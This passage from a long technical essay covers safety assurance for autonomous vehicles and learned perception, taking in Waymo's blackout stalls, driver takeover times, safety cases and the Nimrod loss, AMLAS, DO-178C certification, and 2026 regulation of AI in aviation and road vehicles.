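| about 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
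| after 17:14 | A stopped Waymo blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the most reports of stuck robotaxis |

Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and the city's transport authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 manual retrievals. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, so dividing the total by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. Waymo's lawyer told the regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).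 The city documented three such cases involving its fire department and expects its records to be incomplete, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

This is very close to what Woods calls saturation. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, cars seldom wait long. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, so after 55 minutes (the time between the surge and the suspension) 110 cars are waiting and the last will wait 11 minutes. A modest rise in demand can therefore cause a traffic jam, and a stopped car can trap others behind it, which may then need help too. The real figures are unknown because Waymo would not disclose how many remote workers it has for each car.

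The emergency hotline was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The blackout was a common cause for the whole fleet, triggering requests from hundreds of cars at once and tying up the line for reporting stuck ones.

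Some experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, but Waymo's later account suggests that the queue was the cause. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that "California loses power all the time". She has a point, since Waymo had planned for outages but its plan could not handle the scale of this one. The city also had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting effective help and the mayor had to step in.

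Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next blackout, but in Woods's terms they mostly add robustness, because they deal with an event that is now planned for. An earthquake could close roads and cut mobile networks as well as power. The city has proposed emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them, which apply more widely.

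Cruise's car drove on after running someone over, and Waymo's cars waited at junctions they should have crossed, so neither "stop" nor "clear the lane" is a safe rule by itself. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues for a minimum standard for fallbacks and objects to cars that pause in a live lane where a human driver would not. Asking what an attentive human driver would do gives the right answer in both cases, but this is harder to program because the car has to recognise which situation it is in, possibly just after its perception has failed.

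### People as the fallback

Both companies relied on people working remotely. Driver assistance relies on the person at the wheel, who can act without first working through a queue of requests but has to be paying attention.

People are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a clock hand for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps, and missed more of them after the first half-hour. Better automation makes this worse, because the driver has less to do and more reason to trust the car. When Waymo was still a Google project, it filmed test drivers napping, putting on make-up and using their phones, and then gave up on a feature that needed a driver ready to take over. The operator in Tempe was not watching the road either. Such inattention is predictable, so a safety argument should not treat it as a rare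 lapse by a bad driver.

A driver who does notice the alarm still needs time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph, with no emergency. The median time was about four and a half seconds, or six if they had been reading, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. But these times mostly measure how long a driver takes to touch the controls, and understanding what is happening can take longer.

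At 20 m/s, a driver who needs four and a half seconds to take over travels 90 metres in that time and another 33 while braking, so the warning has to come more than 120 metres before the hazard. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, neither the car's cameras nor the driver can see that far. The system therefore has to warn the driver when visibility drops, before it has detected anything to avoid. Usually the road ahead will be empty, and the driver will remember the warning as a false alarm.

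## Assurance and the safety case

The official who must approve the harbour shuttle could have a file of fog tests, failure rates and plans for breakdowns, and still not know whether together they show that the shuttle is safe enough. Safety depends on the shuttle and the streets it runs on, while assurance depends on what people have good reason to believe about them, so a system can have either without the other.

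A shuttle that will run for twenty years without hurting anyone is safe on its first day, but nobody is entitled to say so if it hasn't been tested. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about very reliable software. It is more dangerous when an official believes an unsafe machine is safe because its file is well organised, as happened with a British military aircraft that caught fire in 2006. Extra testing can raise assurance without making the shuttle safer, and a better brake can make it safer before anyone has evidence that the brake works.

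### The parts of a safety case

Engineers in many industries present their reasons for confidence that a system is safe as a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. European regulators had mostly checked whether companies followed detailed rules. According to Kelly (2003), the responsibility then shifted to developers and operators, who had to argue that their systems were acceptably safe.

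A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the shuttle stops for pedestrians at night". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results or maintenance records, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is good enough. The context defines what the claim covers, including the version of the software, the route, and what counts as "acceptably safe". An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without showing that it is true, such as "the street lights work".

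A safety case supports large claims with smaller ones, so it branches like a tree, with evidence at the ends. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of boxes and arrows. As Hawkins points out, most steps in the argument make a claim more probable but don't prove it.

### A small case for pedestrians at night

Suppose the shuttle's operator accepts one failure to stop for every 100,000 pedestrians in its lane. At 30 km/h the shuttle needs 20 metres to stop. Its camera takes ten pictures a second, which gives it five pictures while the gap closes from 24 metres to 20, and the shuttle brakes if the model finds the pedestrian in any of them. If the model misses pedestrians in 10% of pictures, and the misses are independent, it misses the same person five times with probability

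0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

The model therefore has to detect pedestrians in at least 90% of night pictures taken from 20 to 24 metres away, a rate engineers can measure. Each claim in the table depends on the one below it, and the last depends on a test.

| Claim | Why it should follow | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle is acceptably safe for pedestrians at night on its route | Engineers found no other serious danger to pedestrians | Somebody steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead |
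| It stops for all but 1 in 100,000 pedestrians who are in its lane and in view from 24 m | The brakes stop it within 20 m | Wet leaves make the stopping distance longer |
| Perception reports all but 1 in 100,000 of them before the gap falls to 20 m | Five pictures give five independent chances | A dark coat hides the same person in all five |
| The model detects pedestrians in at least 90% of night pictures taken from 20 to 24 m away | It found them in 9,300 of 10,000 test pictures | The test pictures come from a town with brighter street lights |

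The dark coat is the worst of these problems because the test result doesn't reveal it. Suppose the model always finds nine pedestrians out of ten and never finds the tenth. It detects pedestrians in 90% of pictures, so it meets the requirement, but the shuttle fails to stop for 1 pedestrian in 10 instead of 1 in 100,000.

Counting the pedestrians whom the model misses in all five pictures would expose the error. But by the exposure formula, showing a rate of 1 in 100,000 directly takes about 300,000 pedestrians without a miss, and the picture-by-picture requirement was attractive because it avoided that work. In the safety case, the whole allowance of 1 in 100,000 is also assigned to perception, leaving none for brake failure.

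### AMLAS, from scoping to deployment

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method developed by researchers at the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. Each stage has tasks, records to keep and a fill-in-the-blanks template for part of the argument. Developers work through the stages while they build the model and go back whenever a later stage exposes a problem. The worked example is a camera-based stop-sign detector.

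Scoping starts from the vehicle. A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed, so the team asks how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would match a careful and competent human driver, how many signs the car will pass, and how many pictures it will take of each. In the example, the detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

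These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on the software that uses the detector's output. At 30 frames a second, the second requirement permits a false stop sign about every three seconds, so later software has to filter most of them out. The 95% figure can also hide the same error as the shuttle's 90%, because a detector that never recognises one sign in 20 can still pass if testers pool the frames from all signs.

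In the requirements stage, the team turns these needs into scores that machine learning engineers can test. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses, false alarms and how well the detector's boxes fit the objects. The model must reach 0.90 across several levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which form 1,728 combinations. Because the score combines several kinds of error, a detector could reach 0.90 with few false alarms but too many misses. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask developers to show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, but their example doesn't include that calculation.

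At the data stage, the team checks whether the pictures are relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between classes and complete enough to cover the listed conditions. The example's pictures come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. It discards some of the many speed-limit signs, merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class, and adds synthetic pictures of heavy rain, which is scarce in the data. It must then show separately that the synthetic rain is realistic enough. The team also accepts pictures from a different camera because its resolution is identical and its performance comparable, although this is little evidence of how the two cameras handle glare.

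During training, the team logs each decision and the reason for it. It picks a widely used type of detector and starts from a network already trained for a driverless truck. It then trains many candidates, tests them on pictures set aside for the purpose, and picks the one with the best balance between misses and false alarms.

Verification uses another set of pictures, which the developers have not seen. Testers make this set hard by combining conditions such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. They can also use DeepCert, the tool that describes haze by its density. In an invented example, the score falls below 0.90 at a density of 0.5, so the team could argue that the detector is robust enough if fog on its roads never gets that thick. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues accept that formal verification can't yet handle many networks of industrial size, so a real detector's fog limit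 would probably come from testing.

The last stage covers deployment. The car's small computer may need a lighter version of the software that stores the model's numbers less precisely, which can make the model less accurate. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on that computer and arranges to monitor the model in use. When another group applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, it found a hazard at deployment that nobody had listed. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the tissue, so the group had to reconsider its original hazard analysis.

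AMLAS makes it harder to conclude from a good test score alone that the car is safe, but it covers only the learned component. Its argument depends on somebody having already worked out correctly what the vehicle needs from that component. An AMLAS case for the pedestrian detector in Tempe could have been sound without covering Uber's rule for discarding an object's earlier positions. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with guidance for the whole system, and they list choosing precise metrics and justifying the data as open problems.

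### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The danger had existed for decades, but the aircraft had been declared safe in a recent safety case.

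Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the safety case was produced. The Ministry of Defence paid the aircraft's original manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to write it. Nobody at the base that flew and maintained the Nimrods took part, and very few people there knew it existed. The manufacturers had not properly resolved 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, but officials signed off the safety case during a slide presentation.

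Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes passages of the review that blame a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 30 years without a fire like XV230's gives an observer who knows nothing else only a 50% chance of another 30 without one. The Nimrods were also getting older and flying more, so past years were a poor guide to future ones.

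Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He was judging in hindsight, but his conclusion is believable because engineers can find a hazard like fuel next to a very hot pipe by inspecting the aircraft. He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that their authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also recommended that they be short and that the people who fly and maintain an aircraft have a major role in writing them.

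### Confirmation bias and hidden doubt

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is deeper than one badly written file. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines safety cases alongside other ways of regulating dangerous systems. Hawkins picks out three of her criticisms. People assigned to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't (confirmation bias). They often write the case after the design is finished, when changes are expensive. Producing the document can also take the place of analysing the system.

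Regulators may develop the same bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's view that safety cases draw regulators into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Peter Ladkin asked why, if so, the reviewers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. His question is fair, because any company seeking approval wants its product to pass, whatever form the paperwork takes, but it shows at most that the bias isn't unique to safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

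A long argument can also hide how much doubt it contains. If a case needs 20 independent claims to be true, and a reader is 95% confident in each, the chance that all of them are true is

0.95²⁰ = 36%

Every page of such a case may look convincing even though the conclusion is probably unsupported. With 99% confidence in each claim, the probability that the conclusion is supported is still only 82%. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, wondered how reliably a person can judge an argument as large as a real safety case. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warned that people take false comfort in complexity.

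### Writing the doubts down

Most replies to these criticisms try to make someone argue against the safety case. Squair (2014), in the same mailing-list discussion, said he would trust safety cases more if people with no stake in the system reviewed them ruthlessly, and more still if the case had to argue why the system was unsafe. Independent reviewers can notice assumptions that the authors no longer see, but reviewers who arrive only at the end find problems when the company is least able to fix them.

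Hawkins wants safety-case authors to challenge their own argument at every level while they write it, with independent reviews along the way. In his example of an insulin pump, the first version of the case covers low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. When the authors ask how this list could be wrong, they find reports that materials in earlier pumps caused allergic reactions. They add the missing hazard and a way for users to report others. They also ask whether someone might modify the pump unsafely, and dismiss this because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof. Hawkins would record dismissed challenges too, so that reviewers can check the reasons.

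*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) goes further. It calls a reason for doubt a defeater and distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a recording of the shuttle driving at a pedestrian. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the discovery that the night pictures came from a brighter town. Whoever writes a safety case must search for both kinds and record how they dealt with each defeater.

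Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. "The shuttle is safe" doesn't follow from "we have controlled every hazard on our list" unless the list is complete, so completeness becomes a separate claim that needs its own evidence. ISO and ASAM accept that nobody can fully supply that evidence for a public road. The rule stops authors from ignoring this gap, though it doesn't remove it.

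For judging evidence, they recommend asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e | not c) the probability of seeing it if c is false. Suppose the claim is that the shuttle's model detects pedestrians well enough at night. A model that does so has a 95% chance of passing a daylight test, but a model that fails at night has a 90% chance of passing it too. The weight is 0.05 ÷ 1.85 = 0.03, so the pass is almost worthless. If the test uses night pictures from the shuttle's own route, and a bad model has only a 5% chance of passing, the weight is 0.90. Nobody knows such probabilities exactly, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise rough judgements such as "low" or "high".

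They also suggest having a separate team build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The original case is good enough when its authors have resolved or knowingly accepted every doubt they found, and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the risk that people misuse an AI model for cyberattacks, notes that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for sufficient evidence. Users have to choose one for each system. They also need a way to act on the doubts they record. The Nimrod's file contained the fatal risk, unresolved, and officials approved it anyway. An open defeater therefore protects people only if someone has the authority to withhold approval until it is closed.

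### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found in *Safety Cases* that the main study of the question relied on earlier literature and on interviews with practitioners, who were often positive about safety cases. Other reports describe large projects that used safety cases successfully, but without a comparison they can't show that the projects would have gone worse without them. All three researchers work at York, where much of the method originated, which makes their verdict that the evidence is weak more credible.

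Better evidence would be hard to collect because accidents are rare, companies keep their files confidential, and few would pay to assure the same system twice by different methods. Safety cases also take money and engineers' time away from other safety work, so the evidence would have to show that they do more good than the alternatives, such as detailed technical standards for one kind of product.

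Habli and colleagues outline a study that could make this comparison for aircraft software. Some teams would write a safety case, others a detailed list of hazards and controls, and others the records that aviation's software standard requires. Researchers would first check how well the engineers understood how their software could contribute to an accident, then count the safety events that software caused over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a clearer, more rigorous argument makes very little difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner, but reduces safety events when software taxis an aircraft with nobody on board.

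If that is right, safety cases should help most with new and unfamiliar technology such as learned perception, but Habli and colleagues doubted whether industry would fund such studies. The evidence for AMLAS has the same gap. Teams have used it for pedestrian emergency braking, sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts, which shows that engineers can follow the method, but not that the resulting systems cause fewer accidents.

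## Why learned perception is hard to certify

Detailed technical standards are the main alternative to a safety case, and the most respected one for software comes from aviation. The American standards body RTCA published it as DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same text as ED-12C. The standard sets out how a company must develop and check aircraft software, and American and European regulators accept it as a way to meet their rules. If the same method worked for a pedestrian detector, the official who must approve the harbour shuttle could largely copy it.

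### How aviation approves software

DO-178C requires more work where a failure would do more harm. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, level D for software whose failure would have minor effects, and level E for software that doesn't affect safety.

To build a warning for pilots who are about to land with their wheels up, engineers first write a requirement: below 500 feet, the software shall sound a warning within one second if the nose gear or the main gear is not down. They break this into smaller requirements that a programmer can work from, and record which code implements each one. Reviewers check that every requirement is linked to code and that no code lacks a requirement. Testers write their tests from the requirements, so they know the right answer to each test before they run it.

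Finally, the testers measure coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. For level A they need modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The decision here is

warn = below 500 feet AND (nose gear not down OR main gear not down)

Three conditions form eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

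| Test | Below 500 feet | Nose gear not down | Main gear not down | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

The outcome changes when only the height differs (tests 1 and 2), when only the nose gear differs (tests 1 and 3), and when only the main gear differs (tests 3 and 4).

Coverage helps find code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer has left in a line that silences the warning when the flaps are up. Tests written from the requirement may never run that line. If they don't, the coverage report will show that it wasn't run, and somebody has to justify the line or delete it.

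Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so DO-178C relies on disciplined work instead of a measured failure rate. In the NASA analysis *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe calls civil aviation's safety record exemplary. That record supports the method, although pilots, maintenance and backup systems contributed to it too. The method also depends on correct requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software broadly followed its requirements when it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor.

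### Where a learned component breaks the chain

Each step of the method rests on an assumption that a learned pedestrian detector doesn't meet:

| Step | Assumption | Learned pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Write requirements | Engineers can state the right output for every input | Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values |
| Trace them to code | An identifiable part of the program meets each requirement | Millions of numbers produce every answer together |
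| Review the code | A competent reader can spot a mistake | The code may be a flawless routine for multiplying and adding, while the mistakes are in the numbers |
| Test | The requirement supplies the right answer | People have to label each picture |
| Measure coverage | Code that no test has run may hide unwanted behaviour | One picture runs nearly all the code |

Most of the difficulty starts in the top row. Goodloe calls a requirement an "actionable specification" if engineers can refine it into a precise relation between input and output. The landing-gear rule meets this definition. "Draw a box around every pedestrian" does not, because it leaves the difficult part, defining "pedestrian", unresolved.

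*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network. The software does the same arithmetic whether the picture shows a child or an empty road, so coverage can't reveal what a detector never learned to recognise. Some researchers instead count how many of the network's units the tests activate, but Goodloe considers that target easy to reach and not very meaningful.

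Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, separate the difficulty of the task from the difficulty of the technique, which matters when regulators decide what to restrict. The specification problem comes from the task of perception rather than from machine learning. The Munich car's lidar detector had no learned component, so engineers could have traced and covered every line of its code, yet disturbed lidar data still led to collisions. Banning learned components would make perception software easier to inspect, but engineers would still lack a specification of what it should recognise. Goodloe notes that engineers chose machine learning for this job because it performs best, so a ban would probably also make perception worse.

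### Data as part of the specification

Developers cannot write a complete specification of a pedestrian, but they can write much of one. Labelling instructions for training images have to specify whether a child in a pushchair counts, or a person on a scooter, a shop mannequin, or a reflection in a window. Developers can then add the operational domain, a distance and a required detection rate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) builds on this. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA asks developers in its guidance to set requirements for the data, including completeness and correct labels, and then to verify the data against them.

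A data set still fixes the right answer only for the pictures in it. EASA therefore also asks for a "generalisation bound", a limit on how badly the model could do on new input. The harbour shuttle's night test shows what such a bound is worth. The model missed the pedestrian in 700 of 10,000 pictures, or 7%. If those pictures are an independent random sample, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true miss rate is no higher than

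0.07 + √(ln(1 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 10,000)) = 0.082

That is safely below the 10% the shuttle's designers allowed. But the bound covers only new pictures from the same source as the test pictures, and nobody can tell by examining the model whether the test pictures represent the shuttle's route.

Goodloe hopes mathematicians can find geometric properties in large data sets that any correct model must satisfy, which engineers could then check like ordinary requirements. This is still basic research. For now, one of the few properties of a perception network that anyone can state precisely is that a small change to the image should not change the output. Goodloe cites this shortage of precise properties as one reason researchers have worked so hard to prove this one. The number of such proofs therefore reflects how easy the property is to state and doesn't indicate how much it matters on a road.

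### Cruise levels and runways

Goodloe advises using machine learning first on tasks that engineers can already specify. One example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an aircraft how to avoid a collision. Engineers know how to build such systems by conventional means, so they can work out what the network should do in a given encounter and compare that with what it does.

Collins Aerospace took this route with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) an account of the network's design and operational domain, its training data and process, and its test results. The company and the FAA then used an "issue paper", the FAA's tool for novel cases, to agree on what evidence would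 satisfy the existing rules.

The approval shows that neural networks can pass aviation certification, but Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The function is at level D, the pilot makes the decision, and the network doesn't have to recognise anything in a picture.

Finding a runway is a harder test of the idea. Suppose a network marks the four corners of the runway in a camera picture, and ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position from them. Surveyors have measured the runway, so testers who know where the aircraft was can calculate where the corners should appear in each picture. Engineers can also convert the position error that the approach can tolerate into a requirement in pixels. At a distance of 3 km, a runway 45 metres wide spans 0.86 degrees, or about 86 pixels for a camera with 100 pixels per degree. If the network marks it one pixel too narrow, the aircraft seems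 35 metres further away than it is.

A short conventional program can then provide part of the guarantee by checking the network's output. The runway's four corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation take only six numbers to describe, which leaves two spare for a consistency check. The program tests whether a runway of this size could look like that from any viewpoint, and withholds the position if it couldn't. If the network mistakes a patch of snow for one corner, the shape will usually be impossible. Engineers can specify, trace and test this program under DO-178C, and withholding the position is usually safe because a pilot can abandon the landing and climb away.

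The wrapper would accept a parallel runway of the same size, because its corners fit perfectly. A comparison with satellite navigation should catch that mistake. Neither check can establish whether a lorry is standing on the runway, because surveys don't record that. Goodloe makes the same distinction, noting that software can check during flight that an aircraft stays inside a defined area, but can't check that a classifier was right to call something a Persian cat. So a wrapper works well where the dangerous errors contradict something already known, but when the system has to detect a pedestrian at night, there is usually no other information to check the result against.

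### The rules in December 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI rules for aviation in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leave more autonomous ones for later. The rules centre on "learning assurance", the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new and disturbed input. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, which rules out learned perception that an aircraft depends on to avoid a catastrophe.

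None of this is binding yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA extended its guidance to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

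Industry's own standard, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together as ARP6983 and ED-324, is behind schedule. It adds a development cycle for the model, from data to verification, to the existing process for aircraft systems. The first edition will cover only levels C and D. In August 2025 the two bodies were aiming for June 2026, according to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee responsible, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

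In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. It extends the industry's standards on malfunctions and on the limits of a design (ISO 21448) to AI components. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the component, manage its data, test it, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and monitor it in use. A PAS is a provisional specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020 and has since revised, covers the whole autonomous product. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but sets no pass mark and prescribes no design. Both documents are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

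The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the requirements for manufacturers: an audited safety management system, credible test environments, evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, a data recorder and continuous monitoring in service. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

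Under a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object to UN Regulation 185, the version of the rules they use to approve vehicles and recognise one another's approvals. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation enters into force at the end of January 2027, which is later than the month or so that UN News expected. The United States belongs to a separate agreement with a parallel text. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in that agreement decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of the text, and explains in writing if it can't.

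Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, but sets no numerical thresholds. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and protect it against attacks, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

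Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own laws. But the Act obliges the European Commission to take the same requirements into account when it makes rules under those laws. EASA presents its proposal as a response to that part of the Act.

### Process, argument or test

DO-178C and ARP6983 mainly prescribe a development process. Such rules can catch mistakes before anyone is exposed to them, including mistakes too rare to show up in any practical amount of testing, and an auditor can check whether a company followed the rules. But aviation trusts its software process because aircraft built under it have flown safely for decades, and learned components have no such history. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the ARP6983 draft because it emphasizes how developers build a model over how the finished model behaves. The agency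 wants evidence about the model itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) already asks for both good development practice and independent checks of the result for conventional software. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a review ONR commissioned, concluded that ONR's principles were strong enough for AI but that the guidance supporting them needed reinterpreting.

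UL 4600 and the UN regulation instead require a safety argument. At a UN meeting in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the driving rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The best reason for this approach is that nobody knows the right list of tests. A harbour shuttle and a motorway lorry need different evidence, each vehicle's developers know its weak points best, and a fixed list would soon be out of date.

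A safety argument needs a clear standard, though, and "competent and careful human driver" is vague. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the phrase, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that the proposal accepts more than one approach. Two companies could then interpret the phrase differently and both comply. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the comparison needs objective criteria. It also warned that without independent assessment a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". The Nimrod's safety case shows that this risk is realistic.

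End-to-end driving networks make the safety argument harder still. The shuttle's safety case depends on the claim that perception finds pedestrians by the time they are 20 metres away, but a pure end-to-end system has no separate perception output to test. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN group examine whether such systems need their own requirements, on the grounds that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the causes of an accident are hard to find.

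Performance tests avoid much of this. An outsider can run one, and the result doesn't depend on how well somebody writes or how the system works inside. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking uses track tests in which a car must avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in the dark. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for autonomous vehicles, and another 20% somewhat supported it.

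A short test can establish little about a learned perception system. By the exposure formula, a hundred runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, while the shuttle's operator wants 1 in 100,000. Companies can also tune a system to a test they know in advance. A brief eye test is enough for human drivers because the examiner can assume much else about them, such as that somebody who can read a number plate at 20 metres will also recognise a horse. A detector that passes the same test may not recognise one. Goodloe makes a related point about licensing pilots and other operators, who must meet a minimum age and sometimes complete years of supervised practice as well as pass exams.

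Tests are therefore better at rejecting bad systems than at approving good ones, which is still a strong reason to have them. For the harbour shuttle, the official could set a minimum detection test, have someone other than the manufacturer run it on the actual route with unannounced variations, and refuse a permit to any shuttle that fails. The safety case would then have to cover what the test can't, such as rare failures and unlisted hazards, and an audit of the process could confirm that the safety case's data are what the company claims. The UN framework allows most of this, since it provides for audits and confirmatory tests by authorities, but it leaves the pass mark to whoever judges the case.

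## Assurance of military systems

Under the UN's driving rules, whoever judges a safety case also decides what standard it must meet. Armed forces mostly judge their own equipment, and they also need it to work in conditions that an enemy partly controls.

### When an opponent picks the conditions

Suppose an army is choosing between two detectors that find enemy vehicles in drone images. It tests both on recordings in which 70% of the vehicles stand in the open, 25% stand in dust or haze, and 5% are covered by a patterned net. The table gives invented figures for the share of vehicles each detector finds.

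| | In the open | Dust or haze | Patterned net | Average over the recordings | If the opponent picks the worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 98% | 97% | 40% | 95% | 40% |
| Detector B | 90% | 88% | 85% | 89% | 85% |

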